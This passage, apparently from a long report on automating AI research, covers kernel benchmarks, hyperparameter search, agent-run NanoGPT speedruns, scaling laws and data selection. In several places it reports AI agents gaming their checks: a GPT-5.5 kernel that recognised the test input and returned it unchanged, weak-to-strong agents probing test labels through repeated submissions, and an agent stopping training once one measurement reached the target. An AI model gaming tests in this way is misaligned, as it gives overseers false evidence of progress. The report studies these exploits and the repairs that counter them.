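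Narrow test inputs also make cheating easy. One problem in KernelBench, the benchmark Rozanov and colleagues used, asks for a kernel that computes ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The standard test used only numbers between 0 and 1, so a kernel could pass without calculating anything. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognized the shape of the test input and returned the input unchanged. It passed the test and scored a speedup of 374×.

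A search that keeps the fastest candidate will choose a kernel like this over every legitimate one, even if it turns up only once in thousands of attempts. Such a kernel can also distort a benchmark's average. Scoring 374× instead of 1× on one of 100 problems raises the geometric mean by about 6%.

Zhang and colleagues repaired the test by running each kernel on the original input and on copies multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. They also corrected an unfair comparison. The original benchmark ran PyTorch without TF32, a setting that makes matrix multiplication much faster on recent NVIDIA GPUs with little loss of accuracy. A kernel could therefore appear to be a large improvement just by using TF32, which PyTorch users can turn on with one line of code.

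With both repairs, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, meaning that its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. It still beat PyTorch on about half of the problems. The effect of each repair depended on the type of problem:

| Problems | Original test | With one repair | With both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37× | 1.17× (more inputs) | 0.90× |
| Chains of operations | 1.67× | 0.88× (TF32) | 0.85× |

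For chains of operations, most of the apparent gain came from the slow baseline and very little from cheating. Zhang and colleagues also gave each model five independent attempts per problem, with no chance to test a kernel and improve it. Their results therefore don't contradict those of AlphaEvolve or Evolving Agent Teams, which use feedback from many tests.

Stricter checks have drawbacks. NVIDIA's ban on extra queues also rules out some legitimate ways to make code faster. NVIDIA's harness and the training system in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) both use a language model to look for cheating in the code. In the training system, the model can also flag tricks that don't fit any known category. Because agents keep finding new tricks, people at NVIDIA review every kernel before it becomes a new baseline. This review adds a delay to an automated check that may take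 minutes.

### How close code can get to the hardware's limit

Even an honest search eventually runs out of improvements, because a chip can do only so many calculations and move only so much data per second. Lin and colleagues estimate the shortest possible running time as

T_min = max(F/C, D/W),

where F is the number of calculations, C is how many the chip can do per second, D is the amount of data that has to move to or from its main memory, and W is how much it can move per second. The formula takes the larger of the two times because the chip can calculate and move data simultaneously. In the Jamba example, moving 126 megabytes at 8 terabytes per second takes about 0.016 milliseconds, but the calculations take 0.06, so faster data movement wouldn't lower the limit.

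They then score a kernel by how close it comes to this limit:

S = 1 / (1 + (T − T_min)/(T_base − T_min)),

where T is the kernel's running time and T_base is that of a baseline. A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. With the PyTorch programs as the baseline, NVIDIA's agents had a median score of 0.732, which corresponds to closing about 63% of the gap.

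Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the hardware limit, so speedup alone is a poor guide to how much faster a kernel could run. If the PyTorch version was very slow, a kernel can be 10 times as fast and still take more than 10 times as long as the hardware requires.

The limit is an estimate. It doesn't account for patterns in the data that could let a kernel skip some work, and heat or power restrictions may keep a real chip from reaching it. It also assumes a particular set of calculations, so a method that gets the same answer with fewer of them could have a lower limit. Gains on any one kernel run out, but new chips and model designs keep creating new kernels to optimize.

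### A kernel's share of a training run

A faster kernel speeds up only the part of a training run that uses it. If that part takes a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the new total is

1 − f + f/s

of the old one. This relationship is known as Amdahl's law.

We can estimate f from AlphaEvolve's results. If the Gemini kernel became 1.23 times as fast, it took about 19% less time. Since this reduced the total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of that time. In a 90-day training run, the improvement would save about 22 hours. Making the kernel twice as fast as the original would save about two and a half days, and even a kernel that took no time would save less than five.

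Anthropic's models could rewrite a whole training program that had a lot of room for improvement, while AlphaEvolve changed one rule in a system that Google's engineers had already optimized. This explains much of the difference between the 52× in Anthropic's test and Google's 1%. Klarna's result shows that some companies' training code still has room for large gains.

Faster training code also shortens the slower checks in AI research. If Hugging Face could double its training speed as Klarna did, its standard proxy experiment would take 18 hours instead of 36.

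## What can automation do when each trial is a training run of minutes or hours?

A new learning rate, architecture or data mix, unlike a faster kernel, changes what the model learns, so the direct way to check whether it helps is to train a model with it. For a small model, this takes minutes or hours. Researchers began automating such trials long before language models could write code, mainly for hyperparameter sweeps.

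### Stopping weak runs early

The simplest sweep trains a model with every candidate set of hyperparameters, runs each to the end and keeps the best. This wastes time on candidates that look hopeless after a few minutes. Kevin Jamieson and Ameet Talwalkar applied a cheaper method, successive halving, to this problem in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015). It works as follows:

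1. Choose a number of candidates, usually at random.
2. Train a model with each one for a short time and measure its validation loss.
3. Discard the worse half.
4. Train the rest for longer, typically twice as long, and repeat until one is left.

Some versions make deeper cuts. In an example from Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, the search keeps the best third each time and triples the training. Training time is in epochs, which are full passes through the training data. The last column assumes that each surviving run continues from where it stopped:

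| Stage | Candidates left | Total epochs for each | Epochs of new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 54 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 54 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 54 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 54 |

This adds up to 297 epochs, while training all 81 candidates to the end would take 6,561. If an epoch takes a minute on one GPU, the search takes about 5 hours instead of four and a half days.

Successive halving would save no time for a team with 81 GPUs. The team could train all the candidates at once in 81 minutes, and halving would take just as long because the winner still has to train to the end. Stopping runs early does let a team try more candidates on the same hardware.

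The hard part is deciding when to drop the first candidates. With a fixed budget, a team can train many candidates briefly or a few for longer. Li and colleagues show that two candidates are safe to compare once each one's loss differs from its final value by less than half the gap between their final losses. The team therefore has to wait longer if losses settle slowly or the best candidates are nearly equal, and it usually doesn't know in advance whether either will happen.

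Hyperband addresses this by running successive halving several times with different first cuts. In the example, it starts one group of 81 candidates with 1 epoch each, then 27 with 3, 9 with 9, 6 with 27 and 5 with 81. The last group trains to the end with no cuts. In total, Hyperband tries 128 candidates with about as much training as 17 full runs. On three image classification datasets, it was more than 20 times as fast as random search, but on one of them, a method that also used earlier results to choose new candidates did better than Hyperband.

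### Slow starters

Successive halving works well if the early ranking of trials resembles the final one, but it often doesn't when the trials differ in learning rate. With a high learning rate, the parameters keep overshooting good values, so the loss stays high until the rate comes down near the end of the run. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) gives an example where a high rate that later decays starts out worse than a low fixed rate but ends up better. Choosing by early results favors low rates, an error the paper calls short-horizon bias.

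Suppose a low learning rate gives a loss of 3.6 after one epoch and 3.3 after 81, while a high rate that decays gives 3.9 after one epoch and 3.2 after 81. If 27 of the 81 candidates are below 3.9 after the first epoch, successive halving discards the high rate, even though it would have ended with the lower loss. Hyperband might keep it by drawing it in a group whose first cut comes later, but only 5 of the 128 candidates are certain to train for all 81 epochs.

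It isn't clear how often this matters. Egele, Mohr and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch*, trained 200 random candidates for one epoch each, then finished only the best three. With a limit of 100 epochs, this takes about 500 epochs instead of the 20,000 needed to train every candidate fully. Final performance was often almost as good, and successive halving did little or no better. But the experiments used simple networks on classification and regression tasks.

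Comparing unfinished runs may be less reliable for language models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters at each training step. The loss curves of two optimizers could cross several times as the learning rate fell, so comparing them partway through a run could pick the wrong one. It is safer to save time by making each run shorter but letting it finish.

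### Karpathy's autoresearch

In *autoresearch*, Karpathy (2026) gave a coding agent a small program that trains a language model on one GPU. A person writes only the instructions, and the agent edits a single file containing the model, the optimizer and the training loop. The agent then trains the model for exactly five minutes, not counting startup, and checks one number, the validation loss in bits per byte. This measure doesn't depend on how the model divides text into tokens, so the agent can compare different designs fairly. If the loss goes down, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it discards the change and tries something else.

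The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or around 100 overnight. The time limit also accounts for speed, because a change that slows down training leaves the model fewer steps to learn from. The best recipe therefore depends on the GPU, and Karpathy notes that people with different hardware can't compare their results.

In March 2026, Karpathy let an agent run for two days. It carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, or about 1 in 35 (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). That is about 15 experiments an hour, so the setup must have differed slightly from the public version. The agent worked on a 12-layer model, and according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the changes also helped a 24-layer model. The time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a reduction of about 11%, which averages about 0.6% for each of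 the 20 changes.

Some critics told Karpathy he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods for automating model design that includes searches like Hyperband. He replied that his agent could write any code and learn from its earlier experiments. Hyperband, by contrast, only decides which runs to continue among settings that a person has listed. Karpathy's agent could use each result to choose the next change, for up to 700 rounds.

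Karpathy expects the leading AI companies to have many agents tune small models and to move the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones. This would be a form of successive halving, with model size in place of training time. It could discard ideas that help only large models, just as successive halving can discard runs that improve slowly at first.

Several dozen people and hundreds of agents later worked on the same five-minute task in the autoresearch@home project. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the company's automated system beat their best result. After Recursive removed some minor reward hacks from the community's solution, it averaged 0.9372 bits per byte over 10 random seeds (the numbers that set a run's random choices), compared with 0.9109 for Recursive's own solution. When the system started from a much weaker program, it lowered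 the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, which also beat the community's best, although the underlying models may already have known many of the public techniques.

Recursive's system also raised the average score on SOL-ExecBench, the NVIDIA kernel benchmark, from 0.699 to 0.754. The company says it chose its benchmarks partly for their tight feedback loops, clear metrics and relatively low noise, so these results don't show how well the system would work on slower or noisier problems.

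### The NanoGPT speedrun

Recursive's third benchmark was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. In an April 2026 note, METR counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

Each record also shortened the next check. A contestant with one eight-GPU machine could do 32 full runs in a day at the start and about 1,000 by March 2026. The time needed to run one recipe eight times fell from 6 hours to 11 minutes.

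But further gains didn't take less work as checks got shorter. METR (2026) interviewed two of the main contributors and had a language model estimate how much work went into each record. Before record 19, a 1% improvement took little more than an hour of work, because contestants were mostly applying techniques that others had already developed. After that, it took about 16 hours, and this figure stayed roughly constant while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. The contributors said their tools and intuition got better but good ideas got harder to find. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." These estimates of working time are very rough, but they suggest that once a check takes a few minutes, people may gain little from making it shorter.

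Agents can test ideas much faster than people, so they might benefit more. An AI agent shares credit with a person for four of the 77 records. One of these agents found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a problem human contestants had missed for months. METR classified all four contributions as shallow or moderate, meaning they didn't involve a deep new idea, but many recent human records were similar. Nobody knows how many failed attempts the agents made. People came up with the most influential idea from the contest, the Muon optimizer, which Kimi K2's developers later used. Recursive's system has since cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

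METR also ran its own agents, using six models. Each agent started from record 78, which took about 86 seconds, and had five days, 32 GPUs and a budget of up to $10,000. METR then reran each apparent improvement more than 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. GPT-5.5 had a real gain of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, roughly what one or two human records achieve. METR estimates that each 1% costs $2,500 when people do the work, so they could have matched either gain for less than $4,000.

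METR thinks its setup was inefficient, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the changes were brittle. For example, one agent stopped training as soon as a single measurement reached the target loss.

In earlier trials that started from a much older record, models seemed to have memorized what contestants did next. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements. METR therefore left those trials out of its main results and confirmed that none of the models had information about the records after number 78.

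### Eighteen models on one task

The company Prime Intellect uses a version of the speedrun in which agents can change only the optimizer and related settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach a loss of 3.28. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), two agents carried out about 10,000 training runs. Both beat the human record at the time, but they relied heavily on ideas that people had already published. When the instructions allowed only new ideas, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

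Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, covers 153 attempts by 18 models, this time without internet access. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs. The agents started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. The table shows the best attempt for six of the models:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Length of attempt | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
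|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days | 8% |

Prime Intellect usually started at least three attempts per model and, after a day, continued only the most promising one. Two attempts by the same model typically differed by about 54 steps at that point, so the small gap between Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 means little. The attempts varied in length, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect gave every model the same amount of time, experiments or output.

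### How noise lengthens the check

To claim a record, an agent must train its recipe eight times with fixed random seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. With this margin, a recipe whose true average is exactly 3.28 passes by luck about once in 1,000 attempts.

The margin depends on how much the runs vary. If the standard deviation of a single run is σ, the standard error of an average over n runs is σ/√n. For odds of 1 in 1,000, the average has to beat the target by about 3.1 standard errors. To detect a gain of δ, an agent therefore needs about

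n = (3.1σ/δ)²

runs. Prime Intellect's rule implies that σ is about 0.0013. Because δ is squared, halving the gain means that the agent needs four times as many runs. In the May experiment, a run took about 10 minutes on eight GPUs on average, which gives:

| Gain in loss | Runs needed | Time on one eight-GPU machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0028 | 2 | 21 minutes |
| 0.0014 | 8 | 1.4 hours |
| 0.0007 | 32 | 5.6 hours |
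| 0.00035 | 128 | 22 hours |

Checking a small enough improvement can therefore take a day, even if each run takes only ten minutes. This is a problem for any long search, because the large gains usually come first. These numbers are also slightly optimistic. A recipe whose true average is exactly at the threshold still fails half the time, so an agent needs more runs to be confident of passing.

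Even with a strict test, false successes add up over many ideas. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants in METR's experiment. If an agent tried 650 useless variants on a test that wrongly passes 1 in 1,000, it would have a 48% chance of at least one false success. Agents usually screen ideas with only one or a few runs, which makes errors much more common. The best score so far can then keep improving even if the agent has found no real improvement, as happened with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

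A careful agent can reduce the number of repeats it needs. Prime Intellect deliberately didn't tell its agents that two runs of the same recipe give slightly different losses even with the same seed, because GPUs don't always calculate in the same order. The agent discovered this itself in 42 attempts. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent that knows about it can compare two recipes on the same seed, which cancels much of the noise and reveals smaller differences with the same compute.

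### What strong models did differently

Almost all of the 18 models found the same promising ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The models differed mainly in how they tested ideas and interpreted the results.

Weaker models often rejected a whole family of ideas after one run, or took a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on row normalization, a way of rescaling the optimizer's updates, because of bugs it had introduced. Weaker models also discarded gains too small to pass the eight-run test alone, although several together might have passed.

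Stronger models repeated borderline tests on three seeds and used eight only when the extra evidence seemed worthwhile. They also retested old ideas after the recipe changed. Opus 5 set a record by returning to an optimizer setting it had already tuned. Kimi K3 removed two components from its previous record because a later change had made them unnecessary. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. A failed test shows only that a change didn't help one recipe, and a model that then rules the change out for every recipe can permanently lose a good idea.

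In the May experiment, OpenAI's coding agent Codex also sometimes stopped runs too early, before the learning rate had finished falling. Successive halving discards slow starters too, because it judges runs before they finish, but Codex could have avoided the problem by reading the learning rate schedule in its own code.

Some agents used even quicker checks to decide which training runs were worth doing. Kimi K3, for instance, wrote a small simulation of one step inside the Muon optimizer and found coefficients that performed that step almost perfectly. But when it trained a model with them, the loss rose from 3.2868 to 3.2890. A single run can't establish such a small difference, but the result gave Kimi K3 no reason to keep the change. The simulation was still useful for understanding the optimizer.

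### Short and long time budgets

RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of machine learning research tasks, compared agents with human experts at several time budgets. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours in total across several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people. This helped most when time was short, but they gained less from additional time. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement and soon run out of them, while people keep finding others. If so, running the same agent twice as long wouldn't double the gain, even if each check is quick.

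The models in RE-Bench are now old, and newer ones can make progress for much longer. In METR's speedrun experiment, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 stalled early, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 kept improving after thousands of dollars of spending. In Prime Intellect's study, Claude Fable 5 removed 280 steps in its first day and another 284 over the next week or so, about an eighth of the initial rate. METR expects that agents will eventually stop falling behind people at large budgets.

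### An automated alignment researcher

Anthropic has tried a similar approach on weak-to-strong supervision, an open problem in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend). Researchers try to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measure success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

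PGR = (A − A_weak)/(A_strong − A_weak),

where A is the accuracy of the strong model trained with the weak labels, A_weak is the accuracy of the weak model, and A_strong is the accuracy the strong model reaches with correct labels. If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, a PGR of 0.23 means a score of 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means 79.4%.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion, so each training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. They used 800 hours of agent time, enough for about 400 two-hour runs, and the whole experiment cost about $18,000.

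The agents shared their findings and code, but they did best when each started from a different broad research direction. Otherwise, they soon converged on a few similar ideas. They also did better without a fixed workflow, because it pushed them into full training runs too early. Agents that planned their own work first tested the assumptions behind an idea with quick, small experiments.

The comparison with people favors the agents in some ways. The researchers tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent and combine methods. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them optimize for the test set. They found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

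- They tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
- They changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which told them the correct label.
- On math problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right.
- On coding problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, without using either model's judgment.

None of the researchers had predicted these exploits. Limiting the number of submissions stopped the exploits only when the limit was extremely low, around 10 over hundreds of hours of work. At more practical limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully instead.

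Because of this, the researchers also tested two of the agents' ideas on other kinds of problem, changing only the hyperparameters. The best idea worked on both math and coding. The other worked on math but failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much worse for code. The best idea's high score was therefore not just a product of the exploits.

Anthropic then tried one of the top methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The best version improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The method needed the untrained model to have clear preferences between replies, and on the production data these preferences were too weak. The researchers tried only one simple way of asking for preferences, and they suspect they could have drawn out better ones. This was a single attempt with one method,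 so others might still transfer.

Some good ideas may also have failed because the models were small. Ideas based on reinforcement learning mostly failed in these experiments, but the researchers think they might work on more capable models.

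## How can a pretraining decision be judged before a run of weeks has ended?

A team can rerun an experiment that takes minutes or hours, but it usually trains its largest model only once, as König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*. Developers therefore need evidence about a pretraining recipe before the model is finished. They can get it from the early part of the run, from smaller runs, or from a language model's prediction of the result.

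### How long the runs last

The largest language models take months to train. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 90 to 100 days, according to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.

Some training runs already took weeks in 2010, when a language model from Johns Hopkins University took 21 days, according to Epoch AI. Steerling-8B, the 8-billion-parameter model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), also took about 21 days, on 320 GPUs, but used roughly a million times as much computation. Developers have mostly used faster hardware to train larger models rather than to shorten runs.

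Epoch AI expects the longest training runs to reach the economic limit it estimates, about nine months, around May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029. Extrapolating the same trend, a frontier run at the end of 2026 would take about seven and a half months. But the trend may already have stopped, because developers can add chips instead of training for longer. AI companies publish little that would show whether it has.

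Post-training adds more time. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives unusually complete timings for a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Post-training the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, took 13.3 days, with 8.6 days for supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers) and 4.7 for reinforcement learning. These figures leave out the gaps between stages, when the team prepared data, ran tests or waited for hardware. Post-training the 7-billion-parameter model took slightly longer, at 14.1 days. A smaller model needs less computation, but it finishes sooner only if the team gives it enough hardware.

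### What a team can see during the run

A team sees the loss curve first. Sometimes the loss jumps suddenly, which developers call a loss spike. When this happened to Google's PaLM model, its developers returned to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and skipped some of the data, as *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes.

A spike doesn't necessarily mean the recipe is bad. The same paper describes a two-parameter model in which the learning rate is too high for the steepness of the loss, so each step overshoots and the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The parameters then land in a flatter region, where the same learning rate works and training continues normally. Researchers still don't know whether spikes in large runs have this cause, so a team can see a spike at once without knowing what to change.

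Smaller models can show what a healthy loss curve looks like. The K2-Horizon team trained four of its models, with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, on the same 22 trillion tokens, using settings that it scaled together. After normalization, their loss curves were nearly identical. If a large run departs from such a curve, the team has a reason to look for a fault long before the run ends.

But a model can get worse at some tasks while its loss curve looks normal. Steerling-8B's validation loss fell quickly in the first half of its run and then leveled off. Its scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and stayed high, but its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter. The developers could see the decline only because they kept testing the model on benchmarks. Steerling-8B is unusual in that it learns to fill in masked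 text instead of predicting the next token, so the decline may not be typical.

A model is also hard to score fairly before its learning rate has fallen. The K2-Horizon team kept the learning rate constant throughout pretraining for all but its smallest model, then averaged the last few checkpoints, which has a similar effect to lowering the rate. A team could average recent checkpoints partway through a run to estimate how good the model would be if training stopped there.

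Some problems appear only in post-training and would not be revealed by the pretraining loss. K2-Horizon's small models tended to get stuck repeating themselves after a lot of training on long tasks. When the team applied its mathematics reinforcement learning to a late checkpoint of the smallest model, its attempts became too alike for it to keep learning. The largest model had trouble with unfamiliar agent harnesses, the software through which a model uses tools.

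### Predicting the loss of a large run from small ones

A team can also study a recipe before the main run starts. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its data or the computation used to train it. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use a simple version:

L(C) = E + A/C^α,

where C is the amount of computation, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, and A and α describe how large the rest of the loss is and how fast it shrinks. The team trains a few small models, chooses the E, A and α that best fit their losses, and calculates L for the large run.

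Suppose a team trains a recipe with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation and gets losses of 3.400, 2.933 and 2.602. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.467 and the second by 0.331, which is 71% as much. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 71% as much as the one before, so the next two lower it by 0.235 and 0.166, giving a predicted loss of 2.20 at 10,000 units. As computation keeps increasing, the predicted loss approaches E, which is about 1.80.

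The three small runs use 111 units, about 1% of what the large run uses. If the large run takes 60 days, the small runs take about 16 hours in total on the same GPUs.

Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If random variation had raised the third loss by 0.01, to 2.612, the predicted loss at 10,000 units would be 2.24 instead of 2.20, and the estimate of E would be 1.91 instead of 1.80.

Errors of this size matter when a team compares recipes. Here is the same recipe, now called recipe 1, next to another one whose loss follows L = 1.9 + 1.4/C^0.15:

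| Computation | Loss with recipe 1 | Loss with recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.40 | 3.30 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 2.89 |
| 100 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 10,000 | 2.20 | 2.25 |

Recipe 2 beats recipe 1 in the two smallest tests and ties it in the third, but recipe 1 is better for the large run. A team that only ranks the small runs has no reason to choose recipe 1. Fitting scaling laws can reveal that recipe 1 will overtake recipe 2, but the predicted gap is 0.05, and an error of 0.01 in one small run can shift a prediction by 0.04.

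Developers have made some very accurate predictions. König and colleagues cite Bi and colleagues, who predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. König and colleagues also warn that several groups found that scaling laws hold only while the mix of training data stays the same.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) attributes the undertraining of early language models to an incorrect scaling law. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that as computation grows, developers should increase a model's parameters much faster than its data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate. Porian and colleagues later traced the disagreement to choices that matter most in small models, such as how to count parameters and how long to warm up the learning rate.

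### Why small models need more tuning

Lourie and colleagues argue that poor tuning explains why many researchers have concluded that models below about 100 million parameters are too unreliable for scaling laws. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. With 4 random hyperparameter settings per model size, they saw no law, and with 16 they still couldn't estimate one reliably. A rough law appeared with 64 settings, and an accurate one only with 256.

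Small models need more attempts because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. To have a 73% chance of finding at least one such setting, a team needs 16 attempts with the smaller model but only 4 with the larger one.

A team can test many settings on small models with less computation than one large run takes. If the team increases parameters and data in proportion, computation grows with the square of the model's size. One run with a billion parameters therefore takes as much computation as 1,024 runs with 34 million parameters, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Trying 256 settings at each of four sizes from 4 to 34 million takes about a third as much as that single run. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one GPU, and because the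 settings are chosen at random, all the runs can happen at once.

Lourie and colleagues tried their method on a question that took the field nearly three years to settle, which was where to put the normalization layers in a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. These layers keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range. The original design put them after each main step (post-norm), and later designs put them before it (pre-norm), which is now standard.

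Using about as much computation as a handful of billion-parameter runs, the researchers found that pre-norm was easier to tune and improved faster with size over the range they tested. The extrapolation was less clear because it depended on how they estimated E. Post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at some larger size when they estimated E separately for each design, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they assumed the same E for both. They chose pre-norm partly because it was much easier to tune. They already knew the accepted answer, which makes this a weaker test than a prediction about an open question.

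### Carrying settings over to a larger model

Even if a team knows which design it wants, it still has to choose the learning rate and other settings for the large model. The best learning rate for a small model is usually too high for a wide one, where each calculation adds up more numbers. (A model's width is the number of values it uses to represent each token.)

Greg Yang and colleagues introduced a solution called μP, short for maximal update parametrization. Theory gives the factor by which each setting should change with width, so a team only has to find the best value once, on a small model. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) writes the general rule as

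H*_large = H*_small × (H⁰_large / H⁰_small),

where H* is the best value of a setting for each model and H⁰ is the value that theory prescribes, up to a constant. For example, with Adam, a widely used optimizer, μP makes the learning rate for most of the network's parameters inversely proportional to width. If 0.008 works best for a model of width 256, a model of width 4,096 is 16 times as wide and should use 0.0005.

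The narrow model has about 1/256 as many parameters in its main layers as the large one. If the depth and the number of tokens stay the same, trying ten learning rates on it takes about 4% of the compute of one large run. If the large run lasts 30 days, the ten trials take a little more than a day on the same hardware, while ten full runs would take most of a year.

Changing the number of layers requires a further correction. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) trained language models of several depths. With the paper's correction, the best learning rate stayed about the same at every depth, whereas without it the best rate shifted as the models got deeper. The models were small, and the test with the correction used only one random seed.

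Other teams measure the trend instead of relying on theory. The K2-Horizon team, for example, fitted a rule for the learning rate to models of several sizes. Lourie and colleagues think many methods work reasonably well because large models are less sensitive to their settings, so a slightly wrong learning rate does little harm. But a team can't use any of these methods to judge whether its architecture or data is good. The methods also correct only for size, though the best learning rate also depends on the training data.

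### Choosing training data

Magnusson and colleagues measured how often small models lead to the right choice of data for a larger one. They prepared 25 datasets from common sources and trained models of 14 sizes on each, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size, for a total of 1,050 models. They trained every model on about 100 tokens per parameter. For each pair of datasets, they then checked whether the one that was better for a small model was also better for the largest, judging by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

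Comparing results from models with 150 million parameters identified the better dataset in about 80% of pairs. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 choices were wrong, compared with 150 from guessing. A 150-million-parameter run uses about 2% of the computation of the largest run, so a comparison that would take ten days takes about five and a half hours on the same hardware. Some of the errors may not matter much, because two datasets can be almost equally good. For some datasets, accuracy varied between seeds by as much as 2 percentage points even at the largest size.

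The researchers also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several sizes. None led to better decisions than ranking models of one size using the same amount of computation. Ranking at one size can't predict a crossing like the one between the two recipes above, and the researchers often saw curves cross, but the extra information from several sizes apparently didn't make up for the added noise and computation. This may change when the target is hundreds of times larger, because more curves could cross over that range. K2-Horizon's developers chose their data mix by predicting benchmark scores at full scale, not by ranking small models.

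A better measurement can save more time than a better formula. A small model gets nearly every programming problem wrong, so a team can learn almost nothing about the data from its accuracy. But the model may still assign a higher probability to the right answer after training on one dataset than on another. When the researchers measured this probability, their success at choosing data for two programming benchmarks rose from about chance to 80%. On several benchmarks, including MMLU, they could choose correctly more than 80% of the time with 0.01% of the computation of the largest runs. The method didn't help with two mathematics benchmarks.

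Small training runs can also mislead because the ranking of datasets can depend on the training settings, which researchers usually keep the same for every dataset to make the comparison fair. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on a well-known web dataset and on a version with more of the duplicate text removed. The original dataset gave better results at one learning rate, and the version with fewer duplicates did so at a slightly higher one. A company that tunes its large model for whichever dataset it chooses could therefore pick the wrong dataset because of an arbitrary setting in the small test.

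They explain this by looking at a single training step. With a learning rate of η, the validation loss changes by about

−ηa + η²b,

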